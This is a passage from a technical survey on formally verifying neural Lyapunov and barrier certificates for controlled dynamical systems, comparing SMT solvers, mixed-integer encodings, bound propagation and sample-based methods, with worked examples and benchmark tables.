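x is in D, and ‖x‖ ≥ r₀, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x) · f̂(x, π(x)) ≥ −β

If no such state exists, V is positive and falls faster than β along the model everywhere in D outside the ball. V also falls along the real system if β is large enough to account for the model's error. Chang and colleagues use the same formula for known dynamics, with 0 in place of −β. The same solver can check the gradient bound L by searching for a state where ‖∇V‖ exceeds L.

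Verifying a barrier function h requires three searches for counterexamples: a starting state with h < 0, an unsafe state with h ≥ 0, and a state in the region with ∇h · f̂ < −αh + β.

### What dReal's two answers mean

Formulas with tanh units or sines need a solver such as dReal. It splits the region into boxes and discards each box where interval arithmetic rules out a solution. If it discards them all, it returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the region contains no violation. Otherwise it returns "δ-satisfiable" with a state that satisfies the formula once every inequality is loosened by a chosen δ. That state may be a real violation or a false alarm.

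For example, let f̂ = −x, V = x², β = 0.2 and r₀ = 0.32. V changes at a rate of −2x², which is −0.2048 at the edge of the ball and more negative further out, so no state violates the condition. With δ = 0.01, however, the loosened formula accepts any rate down to −0.21, and dReal may return x = 0.32. With a radius of 0.35, the rate at the edge is −0.245, so even the loosened formula has no solution and dReal must return "unsatisfiable".

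Zhou and colleagues used δ = 0.01 throughout, but their margin for the pendulum was only 0.02. dReal was therefore guaranteed to accept V only if V fell faster than 0.03, which is 50% more than the margin required. A smaller δ reduces this excess but lengthens the search.

Engineers can recognise a false alarm by evaluating the original formula at the state dReal returns. False alarms do no harm during training, since Chang and colleagues add them to the training states. But the loop cannot finish while dReal keeps returning them, so δ should be much smaller than the excluded ball.

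The excluded ball is sometimes large enough to matter. For a two-link robot arm, Chang and colleagues verified a region of radius 0.5 but left out a ball of radius 0.1. For this arm and a hovering fan, they also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the solver proved weaker conditions than the Lyapunov theorem requires.

### The dynamics network in the formula

Chang and colleagues write out a small case, with V = tanh(s), s = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b, and the known dynamics dx₁/dt = −x₂² and dx₂/dt = sin x₁. V fails to decrease where

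(1 − tanh² s)(−a₁x₂² + a₂ sin x₁) ≥ 0

If the dynamics are unknown, a network replaces −x₂² and sin x₁, and the formula must include every unit in that network. Zhou and colleagues used a dynamics network much larger than V, so most of their formula described the learned dynamics.

Chang and colleagues report that dReal took less time than training when the system's equations were known. For the pendulum, solving took 0.6 seconds and training took 25.5 seconds. For the fan, which has six state variables, solving took 51 seconds and training took 24 minutes. For the arm, which has four, solving took 7.6 minutes and training took 100 minutes. Gao writes in *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control* that dReal often handles fairly small tanh networks better than polynomials.

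Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, tested a method that uses known equations and one that uses a learned model on a path-following vehicle. With known equations, the method took 109 seconds on average for a region of radius 1 and succeeded in all ten runs. With a learned model, it took 925 seconds for a region of radius 0.8, close to the 960-second limit, and succeeded once. The dynamics network accounts for only part of this difference, because the second method also has to fit the model and satisfy a margin.

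Hu and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their dynamics model combines known functions, so the formula they check contains a neural controller but no dynamics network. They used dReal to verify the Lyapunov conditions for a magnetically levitated iron ball, a system with three state variables.

### Fossil

*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) turned the whole training loop into a software tool. The user enters the equations, the region and the network sizes. Fossil then trains a certificate, along with a controller if needed, and passes the negated conditions to dReal, Z3 or CVC5. Z3 decides polynomial formulas exactly, so checking a polynomial certificate for a polynomial model produces no false alarms and doesn't require excluding a ball around the equilibrium.

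Fossil was tested on 17 problems, with ten runs on each. All but one of the problems had two or three state variables. Average run times ranged from 0.2 seconds to about two minutes. At least nine of the ten runs succeeded on every problem except the largest, which had eight state variables and a barrier with only linear units; seven runs succeeded there. Verification can take most of the time even for small systems. On one problem with three state variables, the average run took 42 seconds, of which training took 0.03 seconds.

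Better training also helps. On two barrier problems, the first version of Fossil succeeded in 10% and 50% of runs, and version 2.0 succeeded in all runs with the same network sizes.

Fossil's standard conditions include no margin for model error. An engineer can enter a learned model through the Python interface, but must also add a margin β by changing the solver's counterexample search from V̇ ≥ 0 to V̇ ≥ −β.

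### One ReLU unit as linear constraints

Mixed-integer solvers suit networks of ReLU units. Take one unit with input y and output z = max(0, y), and suppose that y always lies between −p and q, where p and q are positive. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, describe such a unit with a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ y

z ≤ qa

z ≤ y + p(1 − a)

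If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints give z = y, and the first implies y ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third give z = 0, and the second implies y ≤ 0. The operations between units are already linear, so these constraints describe the whole network exactly.

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. With p = 2, q = 3 and y = 1, z can then be as large as 1.8, although the true output is 1. If this looser problem contains no violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver checks the cases a = 0 and a = 1 separately. A network with n units can require up to 2ⁿ cases, but the solver usually discards most of them early.

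Smaller values of p and q make the looser problem more accurate, but they must be valid bounds. As Wu and colleagues warn, arbitrary values make the verification unsound, because the constraints may exclude states that the system can reach. (Their printed version of the fourth constraint lacks the y, which would rule out every state where a unit is active.)

### Why the encoding suits discrete time

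In discrete time, the verifier compares V(f̂(x, π(x))) with V(x). If V, f̂ and π are all ReLU networks, their composition is a larger ReLU network, so V at the next state is still piecewise linear and the same constraints describe it exactly. The solver then finds the state where V increases most or, if V decreases everywhere, where it decreases least.

The continuous-time condition contains ∇V · f̂, a product of two state-dependent quantities, which linear constraints cannot express. If V is a ReLU network, its gradient is constant on each piece, so additional 0–1 constraints can express the product there. But V has no gradient where the pieces meet.

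Discrete time also makes it easy to include model error. The real next state is f̂(x, π(x)) + d, where d is the residual. If each component of d has known bounds, these bounds are linear constraints and add no 0–1 variables. The solver can search over the state and the error together, so engineers need neither the margin Lε nor a Lipschitz constant for V.

### Dynamics, controller and certificate as networks

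Dai and colleagues used networks for all three parts. A ReLU network is usually linear around the equilibrium, so it would be negative on one side of it. They therefore added to V a weighted sum of absolute values that is zero only at the equilibrium. They compared two ways of training, one that adds counterexamples to the training states and one that directly reduces the worst violation. The average times below are for small regions:

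| | Pendulum | Planar quadrotor | Full quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Hidden units in f̂, π and V | 10, 4, 16 | 14, 10, 24 | 20, 24, 36 |
| Training on counterexamples | 8.4 seconds | 16 minutes | unfinished after 5 days |
| Reducing the worst violation | 3.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 66 hours |

The controllers worked well in simulation with the true equations. From 10,000 random starts, the planar quadrotor reached its goal 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 times under a standard linear controller.

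But the solver limited the model's accuracy. For the full quadrotor, the mean squared error of the dynamics network was about 10⁻⁴, roughly 100 times that for the other two systems, and a more accurate network would have been too large to verify. V fell along every plotted trajectory of the learned model but sometimes rose along those of the true equations. The simulated quadrotor still always reached its goal, but the verified certificate does not carry over to the true equations. Dai and colleagues had included no margin for model error. Including one creates a trade-off, because a smaller dynamics network is easier to verify but usually has a larger error and so needs a larger margin.

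### Known equations in discrete time

Wu and colleagues use the true equations of the dynamics instead of fitting a network to them. They divide the region into boxes and, in each box, bound every component of the next state above and below by linear functions. The solver treats every next state between the bounds as possible. If it finds a violation that the true equations do not produce, the program splits the box and tries again. If a learned model's error were at most ε, widening the bounds by ε would cover that error too.

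The verification excludes a small box around the origin, where every state component is below 0.1 in magnitude. Outside this box, V falls by at least some ζ > 0 per step, so the state enters the box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps. The state may leave again, but V then stays below a bound proportional to the box's size, and the state keeps returning. This proves convergence to a neighbourhood of the origin without requiring the linearisation there.

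In discrete time, a state can jump over the edge of the checked region to an unchecked point where V is lower than anywhere on the edge. Dai and colleagues set the certified level set by the lowest value of V on the edge, which doesn't rule out such jumps. To prevent them, Wu and colleagues take the lowest value over the whole band that one step can reach beyond the edge, and certify a level just below it.

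They also repeated their experiments with dReal in place of the mixed-integer solver. For the pendulum, dReal was slightly faster (6.0 seconds against 8.1). For the path-following vehicle, with both methods starting from a linear controller, dReal took 421 seconds and the mixed-integer solver took 9.8. dReal did not finish within 2 hours for a cart with a pole (four state variables) or within 24 hours for a planar drone (six). The mixed-integer solver succeeded in every run, taking 0.9 hours on average for the cart and 13 for the drone. However, the certified level sets filled only about 0.13% of the region checked for the cart and 0.02% for the drone. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) addresses this weakness by searching for the controller and V with the largest region of attraction, on systems with two to four state variables.

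### Barriers with kinks

Chang and colleagues avoid kinks by using only tanh units, but many barrier functions are ReLU networks. Some verifiers define the slope of a ReLU unit at zero as 0 or 1. Ren, Xue and colleagues point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) that this is not rigorous, because the theorem behind the gradient condition requires a continuous gradient.

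For example, the network h(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its true slope is 1 everywhere. Defining each unit's slope at zero as 0 makes the calculated gradient at x = 0 also 0. The system ẋ = −1 leaves the safe set at that point, but the boundary check ∇h · f ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≥ 0 and passes.

Ren and colleagues replace the gradient with a condition on the flat faces that make up the boundary h = 0. On each linear piece of the network, h = wᵢ · x + bᵢ. The set h ≥ 0 is forward-invariant if and only if

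wᵢ · f(x) ≥ 0 at every state of every face, including its edges

The condition does not apply to pieces that touch the boundary only at a corner or a lower-dimensional edge. It is necessary because f is continuous. If wᵢ · f is negative at the edge of a face, it is also negative at nearby states inside the face, where the system leaves the set. In the example, w = 1 on both pieces, so w · f = −1 and the barrier fails.

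The program finds one face of the boundary by bisecting a line between a starting state and an unsafe one, then moves from each face to its neighbours. This reaches every face if the boundary is connected. On each face, an optimiser searches for a negative value of wᵢ · f, which would refute the barrier. If it finds none and the system is nonlinear, dReal searches for a proof. A "δ-satisfiable" answer is inconclusive.

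In tests on 24 barriers with known dynamics, the method proved 17 valid and refuted 7. An earlier exact method proved only 5 valid and could not refute any. Verification time grew quickly with the number of state variables. A barrier with one layer of 32 units took 4 seconds for a system with two state variables, while one with 20 units took 5.5 hours for a system with six.

With a learned model, engineers can compare the model's inward speed across each face, wᵢ · f̂ / ‖wᵢ‖, with the error bound ε. If this speed is at least ε everywhere on the boundary, the set is forward-invariant for the real system. If it is below −ε anywhere on the boundary, the real system also leaves the set there. If the lowest speed is between these values, invariance depends on the unknown residual.

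### Choosing a solver

| Model and certificate | Solver | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Z3 | Few variables and low degrees |
| Tanh networks, continuous time | dReal | Demonstrated for two state variables with a learned dynamics network |
| ReLU networks, discrete time | Mixed-integer | Days of computation for 80 hidden units and 12 state variables |
| ReLU barrier, continuous time | Face-by-face check with an optimiser and dReal | Hours for six state variables |

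These solvers are most useful when the system has few state variables and a small network can model it accurately enough. Engineers should choose activation functions and a time step that suit the solver before training, since the exact mixed-integer encoding does not support tanh. Gradient-based attacks are worth using to find counterexamples even for small systems. When Wu and colleagues used only the mixed-integer solver to find them, the pendulum example took over 300 seconds instead of 8.

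If the solver runs out of time, the certificate may still be valid. Engineers can then try a smaller region, switch to the faster approximate bounds in the next section, or use a smaller dynamics network and derive ε again for it.

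## Verification with bound propagation

The solvers in the previous section slow down because they may have to examine each unit of a network separately. Bound propagation instead computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in a box. This takes a few matrix multiplications per layer, and a GPU can handle thousands of boxes at once. Any statement the method proves is true, but the bounds are usually loose, so it may fail to prove some true statements.

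### Bounding a network with two units

Take an input x between −1 and 1 and a network N = p − q with two ReLU units,

p = max(0, x + 2)

q = max(0, x)

For negative x, N equals x + 2, and for positive x it equals 2. Its true range is therefore 1 to 2.

Interval propagation passes the lowest and highest possible values through each operation. It gives a range of 1 to 3 for p and 0 to 1 for q, so N lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3. The lower limit is too low because p is 1 only at x = −1 and q is 1 only at x = 1. Interval propagation ignores that both units receive the same x.

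Linear relaxation keeps x in the formulas. The standard method is CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It encloses each unit between two linear functions of the unit's input. Here p is always active, so both of its functions are x + 2. The unit q is at least 0 and at most (x + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Since N subtracts q, a lower limit on N needs the upper line for q, and vice versa:

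N ≥ (x + 2) − (x + 1)/2 = x/2 + 3/2 ≥ 1

N ≤ (x + 2) − 0 ≤ 3

The lower limit is now exact. The upper limit is still 3, but the line x also lies below q. Using it instead of 0 gives N ≤ (x + 2) − x = 2. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slope of the lower line that gives the tightest result. In a deeper network, the program substitutes such lines layer by layer from the output back to the input, and the sign of each weight determines whether it uses the upper or the lower line.

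### Splitting the boxes that fail

Suppose the verifier has to prove N < 2.2 and uses 0 as the lower linear bound on q. The resulting upper bound of 3 on N is inconclusive, so the verifier splits the box at x = 0. On the left half, q = 0 and N = x + 2 ≤ 2. On the right half, q = x, so the x terms cancel and N = 2. This proves N < 2.2 on both halves. Interval propagation would still give an upper bound of 3 on the right half. Its bound on a box of width w in that half is 2 + w, so the boxes must be narrower than 0.2, and repeated halving produces eight of them.

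In branch and bound, the verifier discards every box that passes, splits every box that fails, and stops early if it finds an actual violation. It must also choose which side of a box to cut. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, cut the side along which the linear bounds change most, measured as slope times width.

Branch and bound finishes if the inequality holds by at least some fixed margin everywhere, because the bounds become accurate on small boxes. The margin is zero at the equilibrium, so the verifier usually has to exclude a ball around it here too.

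Like the number of samples in the covering bound, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Verifiers use fewer boxes by splitting only those where the result is uncertain. For a barrier function, however, the uncertain states include those near the boundary h = 0, which has only one dimension fewer than the state space.

### Gradients and their product with f̂

In discrete time, V(f̂(x)) is one network followed by another, and bound propagation applies to it directly. The continuous-time condition contains ∇V · f̂ or ∇h · f̂, so the verifier also has to bound a gradient and a product.

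By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of its weight matrices and the slopes of its units. A ReLU unit has slope 0 or 1, and if a box contains states where the slope is 0 and states where it is 1, the verifier allows any slope from 0 to 1. In the example, the gradient of N therefore lies between 0 and 1 on the whole box. After the split, it is exactly 1 on the left half and 0 on the right. The slope of a tanh unit varies smoothly with its input, and linear functions can bound it above and below, just as they bound the unit itself.

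Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use such linear bounds for the gradient. For the products, they use an inequality due to McCormick. If a ≥ a₁ and b ≥ b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁

The right side is linear in a and b, so the linear bounds on the gradient and the dynamics can be substituted into it. A similar inequality uses the upper limits.

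For example, let ∇h = x and f̂ = 3 − x on 1 ≤ x ≤ 2. Both factors lie between 1 and 2, so interval arithmetic proves only that their product is at least 1. McCormick's inequality gives the lower bound (3 − x) + x − 1 = 2, which is the true minimum. If the barrier condition requires a product of at least 1.5, for instance because of a margin for model error, only McCormick's bound is tight enough to verify it.

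When f̂ is a network, linear bound propagation also bounds its output. If the i-th component of the residual is at most εᵢ in magnitude, the verifier can widen the bounds on the i-th component of f̂ by εᵢ on each side. Any box that passes then satisfies the condition for the real system too.

Vertovec and colleagues tested only systems with known equations, which they enclosed with first-order Taylor expansions and a bound on the remainder. Their six benchmarks had two to four state variables, and all the barriers were tanh networks. They divided the state space into triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts instead of boxes, and always split these along their longest edge.

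| Hidden units in h | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 seconds | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds | not run |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 minutes | not run |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two benchmarks that dReal finished, even though it ran on an old graphics card. The last row shows that the number of regions can matter far more than network size.

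The paper's formula for the effect of the control input is unsound as printed. It multiplies the input limits by the lower bound on the input's influence on h, even where that influence may be positive or negative. If the influence lies between −1 and 1 and the input between −0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the controller's contribution, but the contribution is zero at any state where the influence is zero. The correct bound multiplies the negative input limit by the upper bound on the influence. The error does not affect benchmarks without a control input.

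### Lyapunov functions with a larger certified region

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use bound propagation for discrete-time Lyapunov functions. Earlier methods proved that V decreases throughout a box D and then took the largest level set inside it. This wastes effort on states outside the level set, which the guarantee does not cover anyway. Yang and colleagues instead require, for every x in D, that

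V(x) ≥ c, or both V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in D

Here x′ is the next state and κ > 0 sets the rate of convergence. The certified region consists of all states in D with V < c. It may touch the sides of the box, because the condition ensures that no step leaves D. This also rules out the jumps over the edge described in the previous section.

In the paper's example, the closed loop is x′ = 0.9x in two dimensions, with V = ‖x‖² and D = [−1, 1]². The old approach certifies only the disc of radius 1 (area 3.14), while the new condition certifies the whole square (area 4).

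The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for both alternatives on each box and splits the box if neither passes. Yang and colleagues run it repeatedly with different values of c to find the largest one that passes. They bias the program toward splitting at the equilibrium, where the decrease is smallest. They use gradient-based attacks during training and run the verifier only at the end. They argue that general SMT and mixed-integer solvers scale worse because those solvers do not exploit the layered structure of networks.

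The greater speed allowed Yang and colleagues to certify controllers that cannot measure the whole state. An extra network, the observer, estimates the state from sensor readings. Shi and colleagues note that this also adds input dimensions, because the verifier has to consider every combination of true state and estimation error. For a pendulum with only an angle sensor, the verifier's input has four dimensions instead of two. Yang and colleagues certified such a pendulum, with its torque limited to a third of mgℓ, and a planar quadrotor. They describe these as the first formal guarantees of this kind.

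Their proofs assume known dynamics. Unlike a controller with full measurements, the observer uses the dynamics f to predict the next state, then corrects the prediction using the sensors. If the estimate is exact, it stays exact. If the observer predicted with f̂ instead, an exact estimate would be off by the size of the residual after one step, so the verifier would have to include the model error in both the estimate and the state.

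### Training until the bounds prove the certificate

Instead of verifying after training, Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the bounds into the loss. They propagate zonotopes, which are boxes that may be sheared and so keep track of how different quantities depend on the same state. In the sign convention used here, the loss adds up three shortfalls:

- how far the lower bound on h over the starting states falls below zero
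- how far the upper bound on h over the unsafe states rises above −τ, for a small τ > 0
- how far the lower bound on ∇h · f falls below τ, on each piece of the boundary h = 0

A total loss of zero proves that all three barrier conditions hold at every relevant state. The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the program encloses it again in each round by splitting the state space and discarding the parts where h cannot be zero.

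The method succeeded on all 13 test systems, which had known equations and two to nine state variables, from each of ten random initialisations. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On a linear system with eight state variables, the method took 1.0 second. Fossil, which checks certificates with SMT solvers, took 47.7 seconds on the same system and succeeded in eight of ten runs. Fossil was faster on four of the 13 systems, most clearly on one with exponential terms, where it took 0.1 seconds and the method took 19.

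These results provide little evidence about neural certificates in high dimensions. For every system with more than three state variables, the network was a single linear layer, h = w · x + b. Its gradient is constant and its boundary is a hyperplane, so there is almost nothing to bound. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues added a nonlinear hidden layer for a linear system with four state variables, the success rate fell from 100% to between 40% and 90%, depending on how finely they split the states. The average time rose from about a second to between 47 seconds and 6 minutes.

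### A safety probability for a learned model

Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, certify a learned model. The system is

x′ = f̂(x) + v

where the network f̂ predicts the next state under a fixed controller and v is random noise with a Gaussian distribution. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it will eventually push any such system out of a bounded safe set. The useful question is how likely the system is to stay safe for N steps.

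A stochastic barrier function B answers it. Unlike h, B is low at safe states and high at unsafe ones:

B(x) ≥ 0 at every state

B(x) ≤ η at every starting state

B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state

E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state

Here E is the average over the noise. The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least 1 − (η + βN).

The proof uses the sum of B and β times the number of steps remaining. This sum is never negative and starts at no more than η + βN. Its expected value never rises, because B increases by at most β per step on average while the other term decreases by β. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. The sum is at least 1 in any unsafe state, so the probability of entering one is at most η + βN.

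The search for B has three steps:

1. Divide the safe set into regions and use α-CROWN to enclose f̂ between two linear functions in each region.
2. Replace f̂(x) with a variable y that may take any value between those functions. If B is a polynomial, E[B(y + v)] is a polynomial in y, because the averages of the powers of Gaussian noise are known numbers.
3. Express each condition as a polynomial that must not be negative on a region, and enforce this by writing it in terms of sums of squares. A convex program then finds the B with the smallest η + βN.

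B needs a degree of at least 2, since a linear function that is never negative must be constant. Mazouz and colleagues used degree 4 throughout. They tested ten networks with up to five hidden layers and 512 units per layer. The systems included a Husky wheeled robot and an Acrobot, a two-link pendulum driven at the second joint. The table gives some of the certified probabilities, with interval bounds on f̂ for comparison. The times are for linear bounds.

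| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 of 64 units | 480 | 0.854 | 0.995 | 26 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 of 64 units | 480 | 0.030 | 0.124 | 26 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 of 64 units | 1,920 | 0.448 | 0.492 | 6 minutes |
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 of 128 units | 960 | 0 | 0.375 | 18 minutes |
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 of 128 units | 3,840 | 0.193 | 0.599 | 225 minutes |
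| Husky | 5 | 1 of 512 units | 1,728 | 0 | 0 | 171 minutes |
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 of 512 units | 288 | 0 | 0.088 | 26 minutes |

Using four times as many regions for the cartpole made the computation take almost 13 times as long, because each region adds constraints to the convex program. Deeper networks lower the certified probability, since the bounds loosen with every layer. The 1,920 regions for the two-dimensional pendulum amount to about 44 per axis, while the 288 regions for the six-dimensional Acrobot amount to fewer than three per axis. Matching the pendulum's resolution for the Acrobot would take about 7 billion regions.

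The certified probabilities cover only one step. The paper does not state the number of steps, N, but its cartpole result with 960 regions implies that N is 1. There, β is 0.625 and the certified probability is 0.375. Since η cannot be negative, 1 − (η + 0.625N) can equal 0.375 only if N is 1. The best pendulum result has β = 0.005, so the probability that the same barrier certifies falls to at most 0.5 over 100 steps, the length of the paper's own simulations, and to zero over 200. A new search that minimised η + 100β might find a better barrier for 100 steps.

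When the certified probability was below 0.95, Mazouz and colleagues added a correcting input. In each region where β was too large, they used a linear program to choose a constant input that moves the predicted next state towards the minimum of B. With linear bounds on f̂, this reduced β to 10⁻⁶ in every case and raised the probability to about 0.95 or more in all but one. At that β, 100 steps lower the guaranteed probability by only 0.0001, so these guarantees extend to long runs. They justify the choice of input by stating that every sum-of-squares polynomial is convex, which is false because (x² − 1)² has two separate minima. The certificate does not depend on this claim, because the algorithm recomputes β after choosing the inputs.

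All these probabilities apply to the network with its assumed noise. For the Husky, a first network learned the motion of a simulated robot, a second learned to control it, and the certified network learned to imitate the two combined. The paper does not bound any of the resulting approximation errors. Given a bound ε on the total error, engineers could widen the linear bounds on f̂ by ε and search for B again. The result would then hold for the real system if its noise has the assumed distribution.

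### Neural barriers for noisy systems

A low-degree polynomial may not fit the safe set well, so Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti use a neural network for B. They split both the states and the possible noise values into boxes, and propagate linear bounds through the dynamics and B together. The average of B over the noise is then bounded by a sum of linear functions, each weighted by the probability that the noise falls in its box. Training also uses bounds, computed over a small box around each sampled state. Larger boxes produce a flatter B, which lowers β but raises B at the starting states.

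This method was compared with sum-of-squares polynomials on three systems with known equations, over a horizon of ten steps. For a polynomial system with two state variables, the neural barrier certified a 0.992 probability of staying safe, and the best polynomial certified 0.681. For a linear system, both certified more than 0.999, but the polynomial took minutes and the neural barrier took a few hours. For a car with a randomly disturbed heading, the neural barrier certified 0.870, while the polynomials either certified nothing or ran out of memory.

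In the car result, the certified probability falls short of 1 entirely because the bound is loose. The car moves 0.1 per step and starts 0.95 from the nearest edge of the safe set. Its first step runs parallel to that edge, so in ten steps it can get at most 0.9 closer and cannot leave the safe set, however noise changes its heading. The true probability of staying safe is therefore 1, which is 0.13 above the certified value.

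### Verifying a fixed number of steps

Bound propagation can also prove safety without a barrier, by bounding every state the system can reach over K steps. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains controllers this way. It represents the dynamics with a ReLU network and treats that network as the exact system. Chaining the controller and the dynamics K times gives one deep network, and α,β-CROWN computes a box that contains every state the system can reach.

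The loss combines the usual reward with a penalty on this box. If an obstacle extends from a to b and the predicted positions from p to q, the penalty is max(0, q − a) · max(0, b − p), which is zero when the two ranges do not overlap. The bounds loosen as the chained network gets deeper, so training starts with a one-step horizon and gradually lengthens it. The program also stores starting regions that came close to an unsafe state at an earlier step, so that later training does not undo its progress. If one controller cannot cover all the starting states, the program keeps it for the states where verification succeeded and trains another for the rest.

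The tests covered two driving tasks and three drone tasks, one of them with moving obstacles. The verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of five other methods, and the controllers stayed safe in simulation well beyond the verified horizon.

A K-step proof about a real system is more sensitive to model error than a barrier certificate, because errors can build up in chained predictions. The verifier would have to widen the box by ε after every step and carry the extra width through the later steps. After 50 steps, the box could be wide enough to overlap an obstacle even if the real drone flew safely.

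## Certifying from samples without a learned model

A bound on a learned model's error depends on measurements of the real system and an assumption about how f behaves between them. Engineers can also apply the same measurements and assumption directly to the certificate, without fitting a model. Samari and colleagues call such methods "direct" and those that fit a model first "indirect".

### When a model weakens the guarantee

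Suppose engineers know only the samples and the Lipschitz constant K of f. At a distance r from a sample, the real velocity differs from the measured one by at most Kr. The covering bound for a learned model is at least as large: Kr + e + K̂r, where e bounds the model's error at the samples and K̂ is the model's Lipschitz constant. For Zhou and colleagues' pendulum, the network's terms, e + K̂r, made up almost all of that bound.

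A model tightens the bound only if its residual changes more slowly than f and engineers can justify a limit on that rate. They may also need a model for planning or filtering inputs. Skipping the model makes most sense when the controller is already fixed, the system has two or three state variables, and engineers can start it from any state. One such system is a simulator whose equations are hard to extract from its code.

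### Bounding the Lie derivative from one sample

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, measure the velocity ȳ of the closed loop at a state x̄. At any other state x,

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · ȳ + ‖∇V(x)‖ K ‖x − x̄‖

Everything on the right is known. If the right side is negative, V falls at x even though nobody has measured the system there.

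For example, let V = x² and f = −x, and suppose engineers know only that K is at most 2. A sample at a positive state x̄ is then enough to prove that V falls everywhere between x̄/2 and 3x̄/2. A sample at 1 covers 0.5 to 1.5, while one at 0.02 covers only 0.01 to 0.03, because the system moves more slowly there. Five well-placed samples cover the range from 0.01 to 1. Evenly spaced samples would have to be as dense everywhere as near 0.01, so covering the same range would take 50 of them.

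A more distant sample can give a better bound than the nearest one. At x = 0.75, a sample at 0.6 bounds the derivative of V by −0.45, but a sample at 1 bounds it by −0.75.

### Sampling only where the proof fails

The method divides the region into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. Every corner is a sampled state. With a candidate V, the program repeats these steps:

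1. In each simplex, dReal searches for a state where none of the bounds from the corners is negative.
2. If there is no such state, V falls throughout the simplex. The program doesn't check that simplex again unless its corners change.
3. Otherwise, the program measures the real velocity at the state that dReal found. If V rises there, V is invalid and the learner proposes another.
4. If V falls there, the state becomes a new corner, which splits the region more finely around it.

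The program stops without an answer if it reaches a very small simplex and still hasn't proved or refuted V. Hsieh and colleagues prove that small enough simplices always suffice to verify a valid V if the region excludes a ball around the equilibrium. The check works for any smooth V, including a neural one, but their learner uses quadratic functions so that the cutting-plane argument guarantees the loop ends.

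They tested four systems with two state variables each:

| System | Lipschitz bound | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 4.6 | 488 | proved |
| Car steering along a path | 3.3 | 829 | proved |
| Unicycle following a path | 62 | 9,825 | proved |
| Inverted pendulum | 12,752 | 78,182 | not proved |

For the oscillator, Zhou and colleagues used 9 million evenly spaced samples. The new method checked about half as much area, a ring from radius 0.2 to 1.2, but most of the reduction in samples comes from adapting the sampling to the system and from having no network error to account for. The simplices ranged in diameter from 0.02 to 0.58.

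The number of samples still grows quickly when f becomes steeper or the system has more state variables. For one polynomial system with two state variables, enlarging the region's radius from 1 to 5 raised the Lipschitz bound from 7.4 to 3,577 and the number of samples from 1,111 to 92,708. A system with three state variables exceeded the limit of 500,000 samples even at radius 1. A check with the true equations confirmed that every run that reached a time or sample limit had found a valid V but could not prove that it was valid within the limit.

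All the Lipschitz bounds came from the systems' equations, and for most systems the program also calculated a tighter bound for each simplex. Engineers who don't have the equations would have to estimate the bounds, with the difficulties described earlier.

### Why the pendulum could not be certified

The pendulum's V was also valid. The learner found it from 16 samples, and the program used the remaining samples to try to prove it valid. The controller, a neural network trained by Zhou and colleagues, made this difficult because it reacts sharply to small changes in the state. The Lipschitz bound allows the accelerations at two states only 0.001 apart to differ by almost 13. Where the state crosses the level sets inwards at speed 1, a sample therefore covers only the states within about 0.00008 of it.

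Zhou and colleagues used a constant of only 33 for the pendulum, because it describes how the pendulum responds to states and inputs without the controller. Their solver evaluated the controller exactly. Hsieh and colleagues sample the closed loop, so the controller's steepness counts as uncertainty even though its weights are known.

A controller can therefore work well and still be impractical to certify from samples. Engineers who plan to use this method should limit the controller's slope before training it, and accept a slower response if necessary. They should also make V decrease by more than the stability condition requires, since a faster decrease lets each sample cover more states. For this reason, Hsieh and colleagues advise against extending their loop to controller design, which they suspect would produce controllers that barely satisfy the condition.

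### Building the Lipschitz condition into training

Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, limit these slopes from the start. They train a barrier and a controller together on a grid of states with covering radius r. In the sign convention used here, the networks must satisfy

h(x) ≥ m at starting states on the grid

h(x) ≤ −m at unsafe states on the grid

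h(x′) ≥ h(x) + m at every grid state

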